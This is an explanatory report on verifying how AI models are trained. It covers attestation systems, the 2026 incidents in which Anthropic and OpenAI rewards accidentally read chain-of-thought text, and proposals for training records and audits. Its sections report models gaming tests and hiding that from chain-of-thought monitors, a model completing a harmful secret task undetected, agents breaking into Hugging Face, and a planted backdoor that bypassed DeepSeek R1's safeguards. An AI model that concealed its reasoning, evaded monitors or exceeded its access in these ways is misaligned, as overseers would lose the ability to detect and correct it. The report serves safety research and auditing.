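Several companies often work on the same model. One may collect the data, another train the model, and a third adapt it for a particular use. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a way to join the records of all these steps.

Each step runs in a TEE, which fingerprints all inputs and outputs. The signed statement for a step also contains the fingerprints of the statements for its inputs. The statement for an adapted model therefore links to the one for the original model, which links to the one for the data. If someone removes or reorders steps, the fingerprints no longer match. The statements are stored in a log, built on Sigstore's software, that makes any change to past entries detectable.

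Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel considered both dishonest developers and dishonest cloud companies, but assumed that the people who run the log and check the records are honest. The chain starts at the first recorded step, so it would not reveal earlier tampering with the data.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the design by adapting the 2018 language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. The prototype's attestations covered CPUs but not GPUs. The researchers consider model signing a useful component, but say that tracking a model's full history needs other mechanisms too.

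### Large datasets and protected GPUs

Training data for language models is often too large for the TEE's protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, and the training program reads records in random order. If the program fingerprints the whole file first and reads individual records later, whoever controls the machine can change a record in between.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, solved this by fingerprinting each record at the moment the program reads it. They multiply the results, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime q:

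dataset fingerprint = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × h(record 3, 3) × … mod q

Suppose three records have the fingerprints 3, 5 and 7, and q is 11. Their product is 105 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by q. If someone replaces the 5 with a 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. The real system uses a prime of 2,048 bits, so nobody can practically find a substitute that gives the same remainder. Each fingerprint also covers the record's position in the dataset, which prevents the machine's owner from giving the program record 12 in place of record 7.

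The final number is the same whatever order the data is read in, so it does not record the order used in training. A verifier has to work out that order from the attested program and its settings, including any random seed.

PAL\*M also covers the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 can sign a statement about its software and configuration, and an encrypted connection ties the GPU to the protected virtual machine. A verifier can detect a GPU without this protection because the record would lack its signed statement.

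Fingerprinting took about 2.4 milliseconds per record in every test, so the proportional slowdown depended mainly on how much other work the computer did for each record. Training the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 took 43 milliseconds per record, and fingerprinting lengthened the run from 401 minutes to 425. Adapting the much larger Llama 3.1 took 311 milliseconds per record, which made the extra time barely noticeable. Preparing data took only about 4 milliseconds per record, so the slowdown was much larger. Computing statistics on a collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74 percent longer. Chantasantitam and colleagues report this increase as 42.5 percent because they divide by the longer time. A developer needs to prepare each dataset only once.

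When the data fitted into protected memory, the program could fingerprint it once at the start, and the extra cost nearly disappeared.

The researchers also modelled the message exchange in Tamarin, a program that checks proofs about security protocols. They proved that if the hardware keeps its keys secret, someone who controls the machine's ordinary software cannot forge or reuse the evidence.

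### Checking an ordinary GPU at random

Many GPUs still in use have no TEE. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) described a way to use them for training with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. At each step, the training program caps the influence of every example and then adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out while claiming to have used it.

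In this design, the untrusted GPU does the heavy calculation, and a TEE on the CPU keeps the random seeds and the official copy of the model. The GPU calculates how the current batch of examples should change the weights and commits to its answer. The TEE makes a secret random selection of which calculations to repeat, and does so only after the GPU has committed. It adds noise generated from a seed, updates the model and sends the seed to the GPU, so that the GPU can update its own copy. The GPU receives the seed only after committing, so it cannot submit an answer designed to cancel the noise. The repeated calculations run in the background, and the TEE issues a certificate only after all of them have passed.

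Like re-running random segments, these checks catch frequent cheating far more reliably than rare cheating. If the TEE checked 10 percent of steps, it would have a 99.5 percent chance of catching a company that falsified 50 steps, a 41 percent chance if the company falsified five, and only a 10 percent chance if it falsified one.

The checks must also allow for rounding differences between the CPU and the GPU, which are usually tiny but occasionally much larger. A company could use this allowance to alter the model slightly at every step, so Ge and colleagues keep a running total of the small differences and stop the run if it gets too high. They also repeat doubtful steps at higher precision and limit how many a run may contain.

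To see what a company could gain from rare cheating, the researchers trained a secret second model without noise and used false steps to pull the official model towards it. With 50 false steps, accuracy or text quality improved by less than one point on every task but one, where it improved by about 2.3 points. They found no measurable increase in how much the model revealed about its training data.

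These results apply to a company that wants a more accurate model. Ge and colleagues also derive a much worse case, in which false steps repeatedly target one person and could increase the formal measure of privacy loss by a factor of hundreds. They argue that a company would gain little from doing this. That argument is less reassuring about backdoors, since a saboteur isn't trying to improve accuracy, and the experiments did not test for backdoors.

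### What happens after the program starts

A measurement describes the TEE's software when it starts. In November 2026, Chantasantitam and colleagues pointed out that it does not reveal later changes. Bugs are common in machine learning libraries, and an attacker who exploits one could replace the model's weights after the TEE has fingerprinted them, or make a different model produce the answer, without changing the signed report.

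Their remedy, EVOLVE, tracks which operation produced a given output, which the researchers call output lineage. When developers compile a program for EVOLVE, the compiler inserts checks wherever the program might write to important memory or jump to an address chosen while it runs. A small monitor examines each of these actions and keeps four flags, which record whether the requested operation started, whether it finished, whether every write was allowed and whether every jump was allowed. The evidence is valid only if all four flags are set to 1. The researchers used a proof checker to verify the code that makes these decisions.

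EVOLVE has so far run only small, already trained models on a CPU, choosing between two models for each request. It cannot monitor what a GPU writes to its own memory. It also requires programs to run without an ordinary operating system, but NVIDIA's drivers need one. Applying it to language model training would require solving both problems.

### When the developer owns the machines

All of these systems depend on the chip keeping its signing key secret. The ROCA flaw had already put the signing keys of some laptop security chips at risk, and Duddu and colleagues cite a 2018 attack that extracted keys from Intel's SGX using software alone. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the hardware forged attestations. Intel and AMD responded that their TEEs are not designed to withstand physical attacks. Atlas, PAL\*M and EVOLVE also exclude such attacks from their guarantees.

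The exclusion matters less when a developer rents machines from a cloud company, because the developer's staff cannot normally open them. A developer that owns its data centre can open its machines, and in an audit of training it also has the strongest reason to falsify the record. If it obtained the signing key of one genuine chip, it could produce a validly signed record of a training run that never took place.

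An auditor could require the developer to train in another company's data centre, or to keep the machines under guard and on camera. Either arrangement would make forgery harder, but the auditor would have to rely partly on people, as with the witnesses at a key ceremony.

### From one GPU to thousands

Hardware attestation is in commercial use for running finished models. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure cloud has a service that runs a language model in a TEE and lets customers check which versions of the model and its instructions Microsoft has approved. The published tests of attestation for training are much smaller.

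| System | Hardware | Largest model tested | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | CPU | 14.7 million weights, trained | Up to 0.3% |
| Atlas | CPU | About 2 billion weights, adapted | Under 8% |
| PAL\*M | CPU and one H100 | 124 million weights, trained | 0.01–6% |
| PAL\*M | CPU and one H100 | 8 billion weights, adapted | 0.2–1.4% |
| Ge and colleagues | CPU and one unprotected GPU | About 355 million weights, adapted | 11–14% |
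| EVOLVE | CPU | 29-megabyte set of decision trees, run only | 7% for trees, 113% for neural networks, on average |

The added times are not directly comparable. Those for Laminator, PAL\*M and EVOLVE are relative to the same work already running in a TEE, so they exclude the time the TEE itself adds. Ge and colleagues compared their system with ordinary GPU training. Across all their language tasks, their system took 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer with checks on a tenth of the steps, while training entirely in the CPU's TEE took 8 to 9.2 times as long.

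Frontier models are trained on thousands of GPUs at once, but none of these researchers attested a run spread over several machines. PAL\*M's method could still fingerprint the data, with each machine computing the product for its own share and a verifier multiplying the results. It would be harder to establish that every machine ran the right program and passed on its results accurately, or to decide what to conclude if one did not. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave these questions to future work.

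Hardware is another constraint. Ge and colleagues write that only the newest platforms, such as those with NVIDIA's B200, fully support protected computing across CPUs and GPUs. The H100 and H200 have to pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training substantially, and the older A100 has no trusted execution environment.

Randomly checking training steps on older GPUs would require many extra processors. Ge and colleagues gave the TEE 64 virtual processors to check one GPU. When they raised the share of checked steps from 10 to 15 percent, the processors could no longer keep up on the larger models, and training took up to 30 percent longer. At 64 per GPU, a run on 10,000 GPUs would need 640,000 virtual processors.

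The tests also left out reinforcement learning. A record of that stage would have to cover the program that calculates the reward, the attempts the model generated during training, and any data the developer supplied.

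## Training errors found at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some programs that calculate rewards in their reinforcement learning had received the models' chains of thought. Both companies had meant to keep that text out of the reward calculation. The errors probably did little damage, but the finished models provided no clear evidence for or against this.

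### Why the reward should not depend on the reasoning

Developers value the chain of thought because a monitor, usually another AI model, can read it for signs that a model is about to misbehave. In one OpenAI experiment, a monitor that read the reasoning was much better at catching cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running.

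Suppose a model has to write a program that passes ten tests, but it can't solve the problem. It writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, and it describes this in its chain of thought. A grader that sees the reasoning may lower the score, and training then makes such attempts less likely. The model can avoid this penalty by giving up the trick, but then it fails the tests and still gets a low score. It gets full marks if it uses the trick without mentioning it in its reasoning.

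Davies and Bearman warn that penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought puts pressure on it to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. The developer might then see that the reasoning no longer mentions cheating and mistake this for progress.

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to Claude Opus 4.5's system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, to clarify that the company was still not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

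### Anthropic's two errors

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported an exception in February. A technical error had let the model's reasoning count towards its reward in less than 0.01 percent of training episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. These episodes were concentrated towards the end of training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

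On 7 April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger error. The reward code could read the chain of thought in about 8 percent of that model's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gave no separate percentages for them. Anthropic later reported that the error had also affected 7.8 percent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7.

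Anthropic had therefore investigated this problem in Opus 4.6 and published a figure for it, but missed the larger error in the same model. The statement in the February system card was honest, but an auditor who relied on it would have missed most of the problem.

Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. The available measurements don't show whether it did. In one test, Anthropic gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful secret one, and tells it to complete both without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26 percent of the time. When Mythos Preview wrote long chains of thought, it completed the secret task undetected in just under 4 percent of cases, compared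 with about zero for earlier models.

These results might come from training that penalised revealing thoughts, or from a more capable model being better at following an instruction to be discreet. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations because too much else changed between versions.

Anthropic also checked Opus 4.6 for hidden codes in its reasoning. It trained two copies of the model from before this later training, one on chains of thought from 11,000 mathematics transcripts and the other on paraphrases of the same text. Paraphrasing would have largely erased any information hidden in the exact wording. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the model probably wasn't using such a code for mathematics. This test can't detect whether a model simply leaves something out of its reasoning, because that doesn't require a code.

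Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic also examined the training tasks for ways to earn rewards by cheating and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It found and fixed numerous problems. During training, monitors looked for bad behaviour. In a separate trial, these monitors reliably caught about 90 percent of the known types of cheating it tested. Neither check was meant to show what text the reward code received.

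Anthropic did not believe that this and other process errors posed significant safety risks for Mythos Preview, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models." Its safety case also relied little on the chain of thought, because Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model reports its reasoning fully and accurately. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that a model can't do complicated step-by-step reasoning about a subject without writing about it. That claim offers little protection against a model that has learned not to mention a simple fact, such as a preference or a goal.

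### Whether the reasoning could have changed the score

Some readers of Anthropic's disclosure doubted that the error could have had any effect. A program that compares a model's completed spreadsheet with the right answer gives the same score whether or not it also receives the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, so training puts no pressure on that reasoning. The three affected areas seem to consist largely of tasks with checkable results.

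Others replied that the reward often comes from a model rather than a simple checking program. Anthropic confirms that preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them, received the reasoning in some cases. Such a model may judge general good conduct as well as the task, in which case it would penalize a stated plan to misbehave. Even a grader that scores only task completion could reasonably deduct points when the reasoning reveals a shortcut.

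The objection is convincing for simple checking programs but not for preference models. Anthropic's 8 percent figure includes both, so the share of episodes in which the reasoning could have changed the reward may be much smaller.

### OpenAI's scan of past training runs

OpenAI disclosed a similar error on 7 May 2026. The online post *AI News* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI said the error affected less than 3.8 percent of the training for every model.

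OpenAI found the error by scanning earlier training runs with a system it had built to automatically detect when training grades the chain of thought. This account comes from *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers. The graders involved were language models that read a record of each attempt and gave it a score. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they had scored 1.5 percent of the attempts.

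OpenAI then looked for signs that the error had made the models harder to monitor. It compared graders that received the reasoning with graders that did not, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards.

OpenAI also tracked the models' monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and it stayed fairly constant. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had proposed this score in *Monitoring Monitorability*. It uses three types of test to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training for comparison and found that the error had not affected the score. This is better evidence than either company has for its other models, because comparing two runs of the same training is less likely to confuse the error with other changes. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

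Finally, OpenAI described experiments in which it graded the reasoning to see whether the reasoning would change. The properties OpenAI measured did not change, even though all but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had.

### Why the measurements leave room for a serious effect

OpenAI asked the outside organisations Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR to review its analysis. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80 percent of the additional concern the error would otherwise have caused about releasing the models.

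The remaining concern is about an effect too rare for the measurements to detect. Redwood describes a hypothetical case in which a model mentions a dangerous goal, such as gaining power, in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only then. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this would happen in

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives ten times that, apparently a slip in the multiplication.) Over a long enough training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning stayed the same in every other way. The monitorability score would not move, because it measures other things.

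The comparison of graders couldn't rule this out either. OpenAI had found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. Redwood points out that those two might disagree 3 percent of the time, in which case the comparison could easily miss an effect of the reasoning on 1 percent of scores.

Whether such a small effect matters depends on how much training there was. Redwood suggests that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5 percent of them were in affected attempts, and the reasoning changed the score in 1 percent of those, then

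10,000,000,000,000 × 1.5% × 1% = 1,500,000,000

tokens would have come from attempts where the reasoning changed the score. That could be more reinforcement learning, on a more capable model, than in almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the true scale of the run but withholds it as commercially sensitive. Redwood calls it the most important fact missing from the disclosure.

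Knowing the scale would help to decide the question but would not be enough, because different features of a model's reasoning probably change at different speeds. OpenAI's experiments are good evidence about the features they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but they did not measure whether a model stops mentioning something it had mentioned only rarely. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with features of that kind.

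Redwood roughly estimates a 3 percent chance that the error taught the models to suppress dangerous goals or other worrying thoughts. Even if it did, Redwood expects that a model's reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do harm. The greater loss would be of evidence that the model had such goals at all. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

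The investigation is therefore more convincing to readers who trust OpenAI. OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft to review and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood found the case reasonable for readers who assume that the missing information would support it, but "absolutely not convincing" for those who suspect that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure them.

### Other ways a model can learn to hide its reasoning

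Concealment inherited from older models may be a greater threat to monitoring than accidental grading. Developers often train a new model partly on text from older ones, and the new model can pick up their habits of concealment. Anthropic reports that it started Mythos Preview on reasoning written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

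Training can also affect the chain of thought even when the grader receives only the final answer. The same model writes both, and a habit it learns in one can spread to the other. Redwood Research thinks inheritance and this spread could each matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, so it advises companies and campaigners not to focus too heavily on keeping the reasoning out of the reward.

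*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly designed rewards as another reason a model's chain of thought can become harder to monitor. It also mentions that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that the model's design lets it reason more internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

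Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from several tests of whether a model's reasoning reflects what it did. For example, a tester can add a hint to a question and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model uses it. They recommend running the tests before and after the later stages of training, which would show whether those stages made the reasoning a less accurate account of what the model did. They found that none of the three leading US developers reports a full set of these tests.

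### How many random checks would have found the errors

Someone could have found these errors directly by choosing training episodes at random and reading exactly what the reward program received. If a fault affects a share f of episodes, the chance of finding it with k random checks is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, the same formula used for re-running random segments of a training run.

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
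|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | 0.01% at most | 1% at most | About 30,000 or more |

An hour or two of reading would almost certainly have exposed the largest error. Researchers outside Anthropic guessed that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice it in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that setting up a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks. Anthropic might then have avoided the error in Mythos Preview.

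These figures assume that the inspector knows the chain of thought should not be there. As with Debian's public source code, access does not guarantee that anyone will notice the error. An inspector checking only whether the rewards were correct could read 100 episodes, see the reasoning in about eight of them, and not realize that anything was wrong.

Random checks are a poor way to find the smaller error, but every affected episode involved a request for a report related to misuse. If the fault occurred in every episode of that kind, checking one example of each type of task would have revealed it.

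A program can also test for the fault without anyone reading the episodes. It changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt, recalculates the reward and checks whether the score changes. Language-model graders give slightly different scores each time, so the program has to repeat the comparison often enough to tell a real effect from this variation. The test can still miss very small effects, as OpenAI's comparison of graders showed.

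### The goblins in ChatGPT

A different training error was easy to see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. OpenAI began to look for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers since the release, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common, but did not consider this especially alarming.

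The creatures became much more common in GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a clue to the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it.

OpenAI then examined its training data, using Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the two words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured answers containing those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI examined. The reward was supposed to encourage playful language, but it also gave high scores to creature metaphors, which nobody had intended.

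The reward for the Nerdy personality didn't explain why goblins also appeared in answers to people who had never chosen it. OpenAI tracked the habit through training and found that mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Some of the model's answers had also become training examples for later models. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

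Outsiders could notice and count the goblins without access to OpenAI's systems, and their concentration in one personality was a clue to the cause. But only OpenAI had the scores, answers and training data needed to trace them to a particular reward. If accidentally grading a model's reasoning did teach it to leave something out, users would have seen nothing similar to complain about.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. When employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

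## What a complete training record would need and what it would miss

OpenAI could trace the goblins to one reward because it had kept records of its training. Developers have not agreed on what to record, but three published proposals cover most of what a complete record would need.

The oldest of these, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), grades how well a producer documents the building of a program. Google published it in 2021 for ordinary software, and OpenSSF now maintains it. At build level 1, the producer supplies a statement that describes the build and gives the finished file's fingerprint, but nobody has to sign it. At level 2, the service that ran the build signs the statement. At level 3, that service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the build's own instructions, so a programmer can't use those instructions to forge a statement. Even at level 3, the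 list of components that went into the build may be incomplete, and for an AI model those components would include the training data.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), writing for the think tank IAPS in *AI Integrity*, ask for much more. They were concerned about spies, disloyal employees and others who might plant hidden behaviour in a model. They suggest saving some or all of the details of every training step, including the weights before and after it, the batch of data, the settings and the random seeds. Each document from the internet would carry its address and date, and each text written by a model would carry that model's name, which they consider critical because of subliminal learning.

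*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system meant for rival governments. Under one of its sample rules, developers would give an independent body commitments to every checkpoint and to the data used between checkpoints. Devices on the data centre's cables would also fingerprint the traffic to and from its AI computers. An inspector could later pick fingerprints at random, and the developer would have to supply the original data to an isolated computer system on its own premises. Computers trusted by each side would repeat the work there and release only a brief verdict.

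| Part of the record | SLSA, build level 3 | Banerjee and Aarne | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Components of the build, possibly incomplete | Every batch, with sources, dates, filters and changes | Commitment to the data used between checkpoints |
| Code and settings | Source code and build instructions | Settings at every step | Software versions, chip type and division of work among chips |
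| Random seeds | Not listed | At every step | Not listed |
| Reward programs | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Intermediate weights | Not listed | At every step | Commitment to every checkpoint |
| Models that wrote training data | Not listed | Named for each text | Not listed |
| Human approvals | Not at the build levels | Who approved deployment, and after which tests | Approval before any use, even inside the company |
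| Link to the model in use | Fingerprint of the finished file | Regular checks against the approved fingerprint | Random samples of the model's work, repeated |

The largest gap is in reinforcement learning. None of the three proposals specifically includes the programs that calculate rewards or the text those programs receive. A record that followed all three could therefore have left out the evidence of the errors at Anthropic and OpenAI.

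Other entries need more detail than the proposals give. A list of seeds doesn't show that the trainer chose them fairly, so the record should also explain how the trainer got them. Choi and colleagues' method, which derives the seed from the data, would meet this need. The list of models that wrote training data should go back more than one generation, because habits can pass from one model to the next.

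The training record should also link to the model in use before public release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

Saving everything would take an enormous amount of storage. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, and its training takes 100,000 steps. One copy takes up 2 terabytes, so a copy for every step would need

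2 terabytes × 100,000 = 200,000 terabytes

If anyone could repeat the training exactly, as with Open-1B, the developer could save one copy every 100 steps and recompute the others on request. That would cut the total to 2,000 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend research on repeatable training, because auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

### Past failures and the declared process

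Neither Banerjee and Aarne nor Cankaya test their proposals against the cryptography failures or the training errors of 2026. The answers in this table are therefore inferences from the facts of each case, on the assumption that the maker had kept an honest record and could prove which code ran.

| Failure | Type of fault | Would proof that the declared code ran have raised an alarm? | What someone had to recognise |
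|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | Accident | No | The edit threw away the entropy |
| Dual_EC in the standard | Probably a deliberate backdoor | No | Nobody had shown where Q came from |
| Juniper's replaced Q | Tampering | Only if the intruder could not change the declared code too | Nobody had approved the new Q |
| Juniper's skipped X9.31 step | Accident | No, but a record of which parts ran would have | The second generator never ran |
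| ROCA | Bad design | No | The method could make too few primes |
| Graded reasoning | Accident | No, but a record of the reward programs' inputs could have | The chain of thought should not have been there |

In most of these cases, the declared code ran as written, but the code was wrong. Whether a check would have caught the fault depends on what the maker had declared. Debian declared only its source code, which included the bad edit. If it had also declared that any data passed to RAND_add would affect the pool, a tester could have disproved this by passing in two different pieces of data of the same length and seeing that they left the pool in the same state.

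Anthropic made such a declaration when it said it was not training on the chain of thought. The reward code contradicted that statement, but a fingerprint of the code would have matched its reference value. To find the error, someone had to compare the statement with the inputs the reward programs received. A developer could automate this comparison by listing the inputs each reward program may use and having software reject any others. A person would still have to write the list correctly.

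Juniper's skipped step shows how much a record's level of detail matters. ScreenOS contained code for X9.31, so its fingerprint would have been correct even though that code never ran. A more detailed log would have shown that the step was skipped.

For Dual_EC, the most informative entry would have been the origin of Q. A designer who knew the secret number could not have recorded the true origin without revealing the backdoor, while an honest one could have recorded a public phrase that led to Q. The NSA gave no checkable origin, so that entry would have been blank. But a blank entry helps only if someone has the authority to stop the process because of it. Kelsey asked about Q in 2004, and NIST still published the standard two years later.

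ROCA would have been the hardest to catch. Infineon knew its own method, used it consistently and submitted the library for certification. A record of every calculation would have shown only what Infineon intended. A certification scheme could require manufacturers to state how many different primes each key generator can produce, but an evaluator would still have to decide whether that number was too low.

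### Tampering, accidents and bad design

A training record is most useful against people who secretly change the process after the developer has declared it, such as the intruder at Juniper. SLSA's build levels might not have caught that intruder, because Juniper's official build included the altered Q. The highest level in an early draft of SLSA required a second person to review every change, a requirement OpenSSF later moved into a separate set of levels for source code. That review could have exposed the new Q, unless the intruder could also approve changes.

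The people who control the record may be the ones tampering. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* includes AI company executives among those a model might secretly serve. If the developer has already given commitments to an outside body, even an executive can't rewrite the history unnoticed, but they could still arrange for the record to be false from the start.

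Someone can also plant a backdoor without touching the developer's systems. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this in 2025 by placing text in public code collections that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The backdoor let users get around the model's safeguards. DeepSeek's training could have run exactly as declared, and an honest record would have listed those collections among thousands of other sources.

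Filtering the listed data is unlikely to solve this problem. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They suppose that the same number would work on a much larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and that its developer's filter catches 99.9 percent of bad documents. At 1,150 tokens per document, the attacker would have to plant

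250 × 1,150 × 1,000 = 287,500,000 tokens

so that a thousandth of them got through. That is still only about 0.0003 percent of the training data.

Once someone discovers the attack, the record becomes much more useful. The developer can look up every document from the same source, find the models trained on them, and find later models trained on text those models generated. Without the record, the developer might have to treat all its recent models as suspect.

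With accidents, the record helps most if the developer has stated its intentions in a form that a program or reviewer can check, as the Debian and Anthropic cases show. Bad design is harder to catch because the intentions themselves are mistaken or incomplete. OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality encouraged playful language, as intended, so no entry in the record would have contradicted the plan, and the saved scores were useful only afterwards.

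Cankaya similarly argues that if inspectors can recheck old records with better software, a cheater has to evade detection by tools that don't exist yet.

A mismatch between a record and a repeated calculation is also hard to interpret, because it may come from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya warns that an agreement between governments would collapse if inspectors treated every bug as a violation. But if they accepted every technical excuse, cheaters would have little to fear. The parties would have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, and Cankaya does not specify a procedure.

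### Who can look today

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 is an audit with limited time and access, similar to the outside tests that companies already commission. At level 4, auditors would check a company continuously, using methods meant to work even if it tried to deceive them, and the results would be strong enough to support an international treaty. AVERI recommended level 1 as a minimum for leading developers and level 2, which involves deeper access, as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

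The higher levels require evidence beyond the company's word. Proof of a training run could supply some of it, but only if the methods researchers have tried on small models also work on the largest ones.

Current law requires less than any of the three proposals. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the origin and filtering of the data. It must also state what the developers designed the model to optimise, which is closer to the missing reward entry than anything in the proposals. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, with exemptions for some open models.

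Such documentation still consists mostly of developers' own statements about how they trained their models. Before Anthropic found its error, it could have told the AI Office in good faith, but wrongly, that its rewards ignored the chain of thought.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and, with each new leading model, a report summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Maheshwari and colleagues cite SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as notable laws on the risks of models that companies use internally. SB 53 requires neither a training record nor an independent audit. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the definition centres on actual harm, loss of control and models that deceive their developers, so an error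 like the accidental grading would probably not count.

SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators could therefore examine it later, once they knew what to look for.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Most deeper access depends on companies' consent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had more of this access than most. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

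In its next project at Anthropic, between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or around 28 person-weeks in total. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

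*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power and the scores of internal models, as well as forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

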